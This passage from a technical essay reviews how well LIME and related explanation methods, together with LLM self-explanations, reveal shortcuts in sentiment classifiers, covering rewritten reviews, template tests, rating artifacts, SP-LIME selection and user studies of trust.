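|---|---|---|---|
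| Support vector machine | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.3% |
| LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% | 92.0% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 95.1% |

The first two columns are for classifiers trained on about 1,700 original reviews. The support vector machine, which only weighs individual words, classified both the original and rewritten versions correctly for between 31% and 51% of the reviews. BERT did so for at least 69%. Training the support vector machine on 19,000 original reviews instead raised its accuracy on the rewritten reviews to 60.9%, so more data of the same kind did not fix much of the problem.

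The classifier's largest weights show part of the problem, since they included "romantic" and "life" for positive reviews and "horror", "script" and "minutes" for negative ones. A lexicon check will count "horror" as a good reason if the lexicon lists it as negative, though in a film review the word mostly names a genre. The workers left such words unchanged, so these words appear equally often with both labels in the combined training data and lose their predictive value.

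A classifier that weighs single words is also bound to struggle with subtle rewrites. One worker changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", and another put sarcastic quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic". But the same type of classifier reached 87.3% after training on both kinds of review, so subtle rewrites can explain only a small part of its failure.

The 87.3% is slightly inflated. When trained only on rewritten reviews, the support vector machine scored 91.2% on other rewritten reviews but 58.3% on originals, so the workers' revisions had their own regularities. Tests on text from other websites give better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers on both kinds of review, and on the same number of originals alone, then tested them on texts from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. Training on both kinds gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For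 the LSTM on Yelp, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 86.2%.

They also trained new classifiers on reviews without the passages that the workers had changed, then tested them on complete reviews. The support vector machine scored 57.8%, the LSTM 60.2% and BERT 49.2%. With 488 test reviews the standard error is about 2.3 points, so the first two had learned a real clue from outside the edited passages and BERT had not. This test measures what a classifier *can* learn from the rest of a review, but a classifier trained on complete reviews may not rely on those clues because the opinion is easier to use.

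Two workers rewriting the same review often disagreed about what to edit. The positions they changed had an average Jaccard index of only 0.26. The average was 0.42 for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 0.16 for the longest. Opinions appear in many places in a long review, so there is often no single set of words that a good explanation should return.

### Sentences built from templates

Rewriting is slow, and it produces few examples of any one construction. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a method that generates test sentences in bulk. Three of the paper's four authors also invented LIME. A user writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and lists words for each gap. Five negations, ten verbs and twenty things give 1,000 sentences. A language model proposes words for the gaps to save the user effort, and the user sorts them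 into positive, negative and neutral.

CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences whose labels are obvious. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one place name with another. The classifier fails if its label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. A directional test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the prediction more positive.

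Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on SST-2. Some of the failure rates were:

| Test | Commercial services | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain praise or criticism | 2.8–15.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8–54.2% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 90.4–100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
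| Negated praise, with other words in between | 98.4–100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty." | 45.4–68.0% | 38.8% | 30.0% |
| Different place name | 7.0–20.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

The services date from 2019 and 2020, so these rates are weak evidence about current services. BERT never failed on plain praise and criticism, but nearly always failed when a negation came at the end. Yet it was 91.5% accurate on the real SST-2 sentences that contain a negation, probably because in many of them the negation doesn't apply to the main sentiment word, or other words indicate the sentiment.

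The invariance tests detect reliance on words that have nothing to do with sentiment. Ribeiro and colleagues also tried neutral sentences such as "I am a black woman". BERT always labelled them negative when the person was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and positive when the person was Asian or straight. Film reviews seldom contain such sentences, so LIME explanations of SST-2 predictions would probably not reveal this pattern.

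Template tests can also be too easy to pass. A classifier that calls everything negative gets every sentence of negated praise right. To prevent this, a developer can pair each sentence with its plain version, such as "The pilot was great", and count only the pairs where both answers are right. Even then, passing shows only that the classifier handles the constructions tested. Microsoft's team had tested its service extensively, but found many previously unknown faults after a five-hour session and about 20 new tests.

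### Reviews that state a rating

People have to suspect a fault before they can write a template to test for it. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents a program that looks for faults instead. MiCE hides the words with the largest gradients and has a language model fill the gaps with text that suits the opposite label. It tries hiding more or fewer words to find a small edit that reverses the prediction. On IMDB it reversed the prediction every time, changing between 17% and 19% of the words on average.

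One review praised a film's "outstanding acting abilities" and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed the rating to "4/10" and changed nothing else. The classifier, a RoBERTa model with 95.9% accuracy, then labelled the review negative.

Ross and colleagues then examined 902 reviews in which editing at most 5% of the words was enough to change the classifier's prediction. For each direction of change, they listed five words that MiCE removed unusually often and five that it inserted unusually often. Of the 20 entries, 11 are sentiment words such as "horrible" and "excellent", and the other nine are numbers or ratings such as "4/10" and "10". Ross and colleagues conclude that when a review contains a score, the classifier may ignore the rest of the text.

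Bastings and colleagues put this more strongly, crediting Kaushik and colleagues and Ross and colleagues with demonstrating that BERT classifiers learn to "largely ignore the review text" when it includes a rating. Neither paper quite shows that. Kaushik and colleagues only list changing ratings among the edits their workers made, and Ross and colleagues studied edits that a program chose because they changed the classifier's prediction.

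Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, measured the effect directly. They trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and altered the rating in 100 others:

| Change to the rating | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Removed | 9% |
| Replaced by 10 minus the rating | 34% |
| Set to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

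The classifier clearly uses ratings, but in 62 of the 100 reviews even the most misleading rating did not change its label, so it was also using the text of those reviews. Removal has a small effect because the rest of the review usually supports the same label, as "superb" does when "perfect" is gone. A developer who tried only removal would therefore have underestimated the problem.

A lexicon check would have caught some of this by accident. LIME's software splits "7/10" into "7" and "10", neither of which has a polarity. If the prediction is right and the top three words are "7", "10" and "film", the explanation fails Chen and Ji's test, and anyone who reads the list will see why. If the third word is "outstanding", the explanation passes. An explanation can also pass when the rating caused an error, because Chen and Ji accept neutral keywords when the prediction is wrong. For example,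 if a harsh review ends "8/10 for the costumes" and the rating misleads the classifier into a positive label, the keywords "8", "10" and "costumes" count as a coherent explanation.

Longer lists of top tokens would help a little. Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who did not test LIME, found a number among the top five tokens for 64% or 78% of the reviews, depending on the gradient method, compared with 1.7% for random tokens.

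Whether a rating is a shortcut is also debatable. A reviewer who writes "3 out of 10" has stated an opinion very clearly, and a company that wants to know what customers think should probably use the rating. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call it an artifact because they assume that the task is to infer sentiment from the prose. The practical danger is that the classifier misreads other numbers, such as "4/5", which is high praise, or "10", which may be a number of minutes.

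### Whether sentiment words are sound reasons

A similar doubt applies to sentiment words. They are generally better reasons than genre words. Training on rewritten reviews stops "romantic" and "horror" from predicting the label, and it mostly improves accuracy on restaurants and household products, where people still write "great" and "terrible". But a sentiment word is only a sign of the writer's opinion, and its context can cancel or reverse it. Four imaginary reviews show how:

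| Review | Correct label | Label from counting sentiment words |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't say that the acting was great." | Negative | Positive |
| "Heartbreaking. I cried for an hour, and I'm going again tomorrow." | Positive | Negative |
| "The critics call it brilliant. I walked out." | Negative | Positive |
| "Wonderful. Another sequel." | Negative | Positive |

A classifier that only counts sentiment words mislabels all four reviews but passes the lexicon check on each one. It labels the first review positive because of "great", which the lexicon lists as positive, so the explanation matches the prediction.

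A classifier that uses the context gets all four right but would probably fail the check every time, as a good classifier can on "not bad". On texts like these, the classifier with the higher coherence score is the worse one.

How much reliance on sentiment words matters depends on the texts and on how the classifier is used. About 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences contain a negation, and BERT's accuracy on them is only about one point below its overall accuracy. A company that tracks average opinion across thousands of film reviews may lose little by counting words. The reliance is a bigger problem if the classifier is used to decide which complaints get a reply, because it will repeatedly misclassify complaints from the same kinds of customer, such as those who are politely sarcastic.

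Asking whether a classifier relies on sentiment words is too crude, because its response to "great" should change when the context changes the word's meaning. A pair of sentences such as "The acting was great" and "I can't say that the acting was great" can show whether it does, but a single list of keywords can't.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

A developer who uses a large language model as the classifier can also ask it to explain its answer. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT classify film reviews and either score every word from −1 to 1 or name only the most important words. These self-explanations did about as well as LIME's explanations in deletion tests and took far fewer resources to produce, but the reasons they gave were considerably different. One problem with the tests was that ChatGPT stated its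 confidence in coarse steps, and deleting one word often had no measurable effect.

Another test prompts the model to list the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment. A program then replaces those words with a redaction marker and prompts the model for the label again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) argues that if the list is faithful, the model should no longer be able to do the task. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object that a language model may still predict a sentiment after all the sentiment words are removed, perhaps from prior knowledge. They count this against the test, but accept that one could also count it against the explanation. If the model still gives the same label without the listed words, the list left something out.

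Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on SST sentences. On the English sentences, agreement between the words the models named and the words people had marked was mostly moderate, with a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Masking the models' words lowered the probability of the right answer at least as much as masking the people's words, and generally more than masking the words two gradient-based methods ranked highest. The comparison with the gradient-based methods somewhat favored the models' words, because Brandl and Eberle ordered those words by checking which ones lowered the probability most, but used the gradient-based methods' own rankings. When they masked the models' words in random order, the probability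 fell less.

A third approach is to have the model edit the review until its own answer changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and a sentence-pair task. The model classifies the text, rewrites it with as few changes as possible, and then classifies the new version. Larger models changed their own answer more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. On film reviews, the models often simply swapped sentiment words. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, the two larger models changed their own answer on at least 94% of reviews.

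Success at this is limited evidence that a model can identify its own reasons, because replacing "great" with "terrible" throughout a review would change most classifiers' answers. A model can therefore succeed by using common patterns in negative reviews, without any information about itself. The prompt also affects the results. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence first, the edits overlapped more with the words people had marked but changed the answer less often, so the explanations were more plausible but less faithful.

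Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a test that is harder to pass by writing well. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a *different* question. The questions came from tables of real cases, such as patients with or without heart disease, and the second case differed from the first in at most two features. Five other language models acted as observers and made each prediction with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

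gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is a third, because a third of the errors are gone. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and others that newer versions have since replaced, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Every model's explanations were useful on average, but between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. But it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

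Mayne and colleagues also gave the observers explanations by a different model that had reached the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage is small. The other model's explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit comes from having a sensible reason for the answer, regardless of which model wrote it.

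The form of the explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), an observer predicted how three models would answer further questions about a passage. Naming the most influential word changed accuracy by −1.1 to 0.6 points. Naming the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, and showing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. These results are discouraging for lists of keywords, although a single word is probably more informative about a film review than about a question on an encyclopedia article.

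Neither experiment covers sentiment, and a review has far more features than a patient record with a dozen entries. But the rewritten IMDB reviews would suit the same test, and so would reviews with altered ratings. If a model's explanation attributes a positive label to the outstanding acting, an observer will expect the same label after "7/10" becomes "4/10". If the label changes, the explanation left out something that affected it. Training might make such omissions rarer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted word only when it had changed their answer. The correlation between mentioning the word and the word changing the answer rose from near zero to as high as 0.66.

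## Judging a whole model from many explanations

LIME explains one prediction at a time, but a developer usually has to decide whether to use the classifier at all. One or two explanations are too few for that, and reading one for each of the IMDB dataset's 25,000 test reviews would take too long. The 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues therefore adds SP-LIME (submodular pick LIME), which selects a small set of texts whose explanations together include the words that most affect the classifier's predictions.

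### How SP-LIME chooses the texts

SP-LIME starts by running LIME on many texts and putting the word weights into a table W, with a row for each text and a column for each word. The entry W_ij is the size of word j's weight in text i, ignoring its sign, or zero if the explanation of text i leaves the word out. Every word then gets an importance:

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

A word is more important if it has large weights in many texts. Its importance is the square root of its total weight, which keeps common words from dominating, since a word with 100 times the total weight gets only ten times the importance.

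The coverage of a set V of texts is the total importance of the words in their explanations:

c(V) = Σ_j I_j · (1 if W_ij > 0 for at least one text i in V, otherwise 0)

Each word counts once, so a text whose explanation contains only words already covered adds nothing. The user decides how many texts to read, and SP-LIME looks for the set of that size with the highest coverage. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so SP-LIME builds a set greedily, always adding the text that increases coverage most. The gain from adding a text never grows as the set grows, a property called submodularity, so the greedy set is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

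Here are imaginary weights for five film reviews:

| Review | great | boring | 10 | plot | acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.17 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Importance | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The weights of "great" add up to 0.81, so its importance is the square root of that, 0.9. Review B covers "great", "plot" and "acting", whose total importance is 1.6, more than for any other review, so SP-LIME picks it first. After that, A and E add nothing, C adds 0.5 and D adds 0.7. A user who reads two reviews gets B and D, with a coverage of 2.3.

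Reviews C and D would have covered 2.5. They would also have included the "10", which may come from a rating and is the entry in the table that most deserves a closer look. If SP-LIME picks three reviews, it adds C and covers every word.

Review B also gets the full 0.4 for "plot", although the word's weight there is only 0.04. Coverage counts any nonzero weight, even one that is only random error. Setting a weight to zero when it is smaller than its spread across repeated runs would reduce this problem.

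According to the LIME documentation, the software by default draws 1,000 texts at random, explains each with up to ten words, and returns five of the explanations. With 5,000 perturbed texts per explanation, that takes five million calls to the classifier. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the amount of computation as a major challenge. Explaining all 1,000 texts would take up to 50 minutes for the random forest that took under three seconds per explanation. For a prompted large language model, it could cost a few thousand dollars at the prices quoted earlier for IMDB.

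### What the chosen texts can miss

Rare shortcuts get little importance. Suppose an actor's name appears in three of the 1,000 reviews, with a weight of 0.2 each time, and "great" has the same weight in 100 reviews. The importance is √0.6, or 0.77, for the name and √20, or 4.5, for "great". Many ordinary words would rank above the name, so a user who reads five reviews would probably not see it. The actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted were about this rare, and they still changed many predictions.

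SP-LIME also inherits LIME's trouble with combinations of words. If "bad" gets a weight of zero in "not bad", the table doesn't record its effect there. SP-LIME loses more information by ignoring the signs of the weights. If "bad" has a weight of −0.3 in one review and +0.3 in another, the table adds them up to 0.6, as if the word had counted against the film both times. The change of sign might come from proper handling of negation or from a fault, and a user who keeps the signed weights can go back and check.

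LIME also cannot list words that are missing from the text, although a classifier may make a mistake because its usual clue is absent. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with an image classifier and an artificial patch added to training pictures of sheep. The misclassified test picture did not contain the patch, so no explanation of that picture alone could reveal it. The most influential training pictures revealed it because they showed sheep with the patch. Similarly, the newsgroup classifier may get a web page about atheism wrong because the page lacks the word "Posting", which LIME could not list.

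A random sample of texts can show how common a fault is, but SP-LIME's selection can't, because it chooses texts for variety. If a shortcut appears in none of 100 randomly chosen explanations, it probably affects fewer than about 3% of the texts, because a shortcut that affected 3% would be absent from such a sample only about 5% of the time. This assumes that LIME finds the shortcut whenever the classifier uses it and that the reader recognises it.

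On ordinary test data a shortcut mostly leads to correct answers, so the classifier's errors are worth examining separately. For "Posting", the cases that can reveal the shortcut are the few Christian posts with the same header. Ravuru and Srivastava use such cases to screen for shortcuts. They take texts that contain a pattern but whose label contradicts it, and check whether the model predicts the label associated with the pattern more often than it does when the pattern is absent.

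People may miss serious problems when they read a classifier's errors without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and did not notice the serious problems in it.

A program can also search for patterns that nobody has thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model propose patterns as small executable rules. They keep the rules whose link to a label holds up in a second part of the data, then run the same editing test as on MNLI. For sentiment, the search produced ten word patterns each for SST-2 and IMDB. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT depended on none of them. Removing them changed the average probability by less than one percentage point.

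Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result, because sentiment words express what the labels measure. But their edits have to keep the meaning, so another favourable word may have replaced the one removed. The result suggests that BERT does not depend on any one of these words, but the classifier could still use shortcuts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that BERT trained on IMDB does use ratings, which were presumably not among the eight patterns tested.

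### The 2016 experiments on choosing a model

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested SP-LIME with a program in place of a person. They added ten fake features to reviews of books and DVDs. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews with one label and 20% of those with the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both, so a classifier that had learned to use it would lose accuracy. They then trained pairs of random forests until they had two with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart.

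The program had to choose the better forest using a limited number of explanations. It marked every fake feature in them as untrustworthy, used LIME's surrogates to count the predictions that would change without the marked features, and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME with texts selected by SP-LIME did best, and its lead over LIME with randomly selected texts was large when the program had only a few explanations.

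The simulated user had two advantages over a real one. It recognised every fake feature with certainty, and the features were common. A feature in 15% of reviews has an 80% chance of turning up in at least one of ten random reviews.

The next experiment asked real people to compare the two newsgroup classifiers. The one with higher held-out accuracy was much worse on web pages. Crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with at most six words in each explanation. They then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes, and SP-LIME's selection of posts with random selection. They used 100 workers for each of the four combinations.

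Most workers in every group chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With LIME explanations of random posts, 75% chose correctly, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, and considerably more did when SP-LIME selected the posts.

This is good evidence that explanations can help people compare two models, but judging a single model is harder. The workers knew they had to choose between the two classifiers, and they could see "Posting" beside the more sensible words from the cleaned one. A developer with one classifier has nothing to compare it with unless they train a second version on different data.

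### Repairing a classifier by deleting words

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked crowd workers to improve the worse newsgroup classifier. Each worker saw ten explanations, each containing ten words, and marked the words that should not matter. The researchers removed those words from the training data, trained a new classifier for each worker, and showed each new classifier's explanations to five more people. The ten workers in the first round produced ten classifiers, and the next two rounds produced 50 and 250.

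The workers spent an average of 3.6 minutes per round, or just under 11 minutes for the three rounds that produced a finished classifier. Along each path they removed about 200 words when SP-LIME chose the posts and 157 when the posts were chosen at random. Average accuracy on the religious web pages rose clearly, and rose more with SP-LIME, although the workers did not know the web pages existed. The workers also often chose the same words. Of the roughly 200 removed with SP-LIME, at least half of the workers chose 174, and all of them chose 68.

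The test on web pages makes this result convincing. The repeated rounds also matter, because a retrained classifier can start to rely on another header word once the first is removed.

Deleting words works well when a classifier weighs single words and its fault is relying on words unrelated to the topic. It would work badly for "horror" in film reviews, which is sometimes a genre and sometimes a complaint. It is also the wrong remedy when a classifier wrongly treats a word as evidence for a label but needs that word to interpret the text. In comments about identity, for example, a classifier trained without the word "gay" cannot recognise abuse that uses it.

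Ravuru and Srivastava repair a classifier without removing any words. They group the training texts by label and by whether they contain a confirmed pattern, take the same number from each group, and retrain only the network's final layer on this balanced set. They tested the repair on online comments labelled as toxic or not, measuring accuracy in 16 groups defined by label and the identity mentioned. BERT's lowest group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The same repair did not help BERT on sentence pairs, so a developer still has to test the repaired classifier on data where the shortcut fails.

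### The wolf in the snow

In the best-known experiment in the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. It was right about eight of the animals and wrong about a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered both questions again after seeing LIME's explanations.

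| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group. Answering the same questions twice about the same ten pictures may have made some students look harder at the backgrounds. Nearly half of the students had already thought of snow, since both errors suggested it.

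In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the fault beforehand, and it was easy to see once an explanation highlighted it. Anyone can tell that "Host" is not a religious word and that snow is not part of a wolf. The experiments show that people can use LIME to recognise an obvious fault, but a developer needs more than that when the fault could be anything.

### Faults that users do not suspect

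Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this harder case with image classifiers. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one label. They checked that adding the planted feature to other images made the classifier predict that label more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained reliable classifiers, in which adding the feature had this effect less than 10% of the time.

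They did not test LIME. Their methods included SmoothGrad, which highlights pixels using averaged gradients, TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, and a ranking of the most influential training pictures. In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group knew about possible shortcuts and the other did not. The table gives median ratings:

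| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when users don't know what to look for. Still, without a warning, the median rating of the faulty model was 3 among people who saw an explanation and 4 among those who saw none, so the explanations did cause some doubt. But a developer who has some doubts may still release the classifier.

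The gradient methods also raised false alarms. On X-rays of hands, Adebayo and colleagues compared each explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the hospital tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate. Explanations scored 0.65 to 0.81 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for classifiers that ignored it. A user who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that a classifier relied on it when it did not.

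*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the negative result is, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Text could also be an easier case than pictures, because LIME returns a word that the reader can recognise, while a highlighted background doesn't show whether the blur or the colour mattered. That helps with "Posting" but much less with "a" and "can", which a reader will probably dismiss as noise.

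### Predicting what the classifier will do

Explanations that give people a good understanding of a classifier should let them predict its answers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 trained undergraduates and two classifiers, a neural one for film-review sentences and one that predicted income from tables of personal data. In one task, the students studied explained examples and then predicted the classifier's answers to new ones. In the other, they saw an input with its prediction and explanation, then predicted the classifier's answer to an edited version.

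The students predicted the classifier's answers for the same texts before and after seeing the explanations, so any improvement came from the explanations or from chance. Because half of those answers were wrong by design, a student could not succeed just by giving the correct sentiment.

| Data | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
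| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 points | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Income | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |

LIME clearly helped with the tables. There is no evidence that it helped with text, although the interval is wide enough to include a useful gain. None of the other four methods had a statistically significant effect on text either.

LIME's word weights describe the effect of removing words from a sentence, so they contain no information about adding new ones. In one failure, the classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. LIME's explanation had an intercept of 0.91 and gave five words weights below 0.04, which suggested that almost no edit would change the prediction. But the label changed to negative when the sentence was edited to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which adds words such as "devoid".

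The students rated how well each explanation revealed the classifier's reasons, and LIME's text explanations averaged 4.78 out of 7, the highest of the five methods. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that explanations with higher ratings led to better predictions. On text, one extra rating point was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. People who say a LIME plot helped them understand a classifier may therefore be no better at predicting its outputs.

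The students did not use SP-LIME, and some found it hard to remember 16 explained examples. A better selection might have helped them. Researchers increasingly replace people with language models in such tests, as Mayne and colleagues did, which makes much larger samples practical. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations, so a good prediction needn't mean that the explanation was informative.

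### Accepting wrong advice

Explanations can also make people too trusting. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) studied this with LIME. Crowd workers judged the sentiment of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews with help from a RoBERTa classifier, which was right on 84% of them. Some workers saw the classifier's prediction and confidence, while others also saw LIME's top words highlighted in the review. Each condition had about 100 workers, who learned after every review whether they had been right and earned a bonus for beating the classifier.

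On beer reviews, workers without help were 82% accurate. Seeing the classifier's prediction and confidence raised this to 89%, and adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Highlighting the words for the predicted label had two opposite effects that don't show in the average. People accepted the classifier's answer more often whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

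On book reviews, however, highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its errors on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less.

In another condition, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand. These phrases were persuasive but contained no information about what the classifier had used. On beer reviews, workers who saw them were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the classifier's confidence, but more of them found the assistance useful (70% compared with 57%).

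The workers were judging reviews, not the classifier, but the same habit could mislead a developer. Nearly every film review, including many negative ones, contains some word of praise, so a highlighted "perfect" can make a wrong prediction look reasonable. Highlighting the evidence for both labels is an easy precaution that reduced the tendency to follow wrong advice in the pilot study.

More recent studies suggest the same. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, gave 83 people a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Some saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a line about who had built the model. Others also saw accurate but irrelevant details, such as overall accuracy, charts of the candidate's scores and similar candidates.

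People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. When the model was wrong, they followed it in 89.3% of cases, compared with 75.3% for the others. Nobody worked out the full rule. The model's accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would have scored by predicting that every candidate would pass.

Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature weights, which would have immediately exposed the use of race and gender, so their study doesn't count against LIME. It does give a reason to be careful with everything presented with an explanation, since correct statistics and attractive charts can raise trust without helping anyone judge the model.

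Visible flaws in an explanation can have the opposite effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. For LIME, this suggests showing how much the weights change between runs instead of a single bar chart, though none of these studies tested that.

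### What an assessment should report

*Explainability Fact Sheets* provides a template for describing explanation methods and a completed sheet for LIME. A developer who uses LIME to judge a particular classifier should keep a similar record of the assessment. The record should begin with the direct test, because a long list of settings could impress readers without informing them.

The direct test needs new texts because, among the hundreds of words in 100 explanations, a few will look suspicious by chance, and testing them on the same texts would partly reproduce the same chance pattern. The developer should also choose the number of texts and the selection method before reading any explanations. Otherwise it is easy to stop at the first two plots that look sensible.

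An imaginary report on a film-review classifier might contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct test | In 200 new reviews with a rating, reversing the rating changed 34% of predictions. Changing another number, such as the running time, changed 2%. |
| Texts | 100 random test reviews, 50 errors and 20 reviews chosen by SP-LIME from 1,000. |
| Finding | A rating was among the top three words in 9 of the random reviews and 14 of the errors. |
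| Baseline | Three random words included a rating in 1 of the same 100 random reviews. |
| Settings | Ribeiro's package, probability of the predicted label, 5,000 perturbed texts, kernel width 25, words deleted, repeated words treated as one, all words fitted and the top three read. |
| Fit | Median R² 0.81, lowest 0.34. Twelve reviews fell below 0.5, and the report lists them separately. |
| Spread across runs | Ten runs per review. The same three words came top in every run for 71 of the 100 random reviews. |
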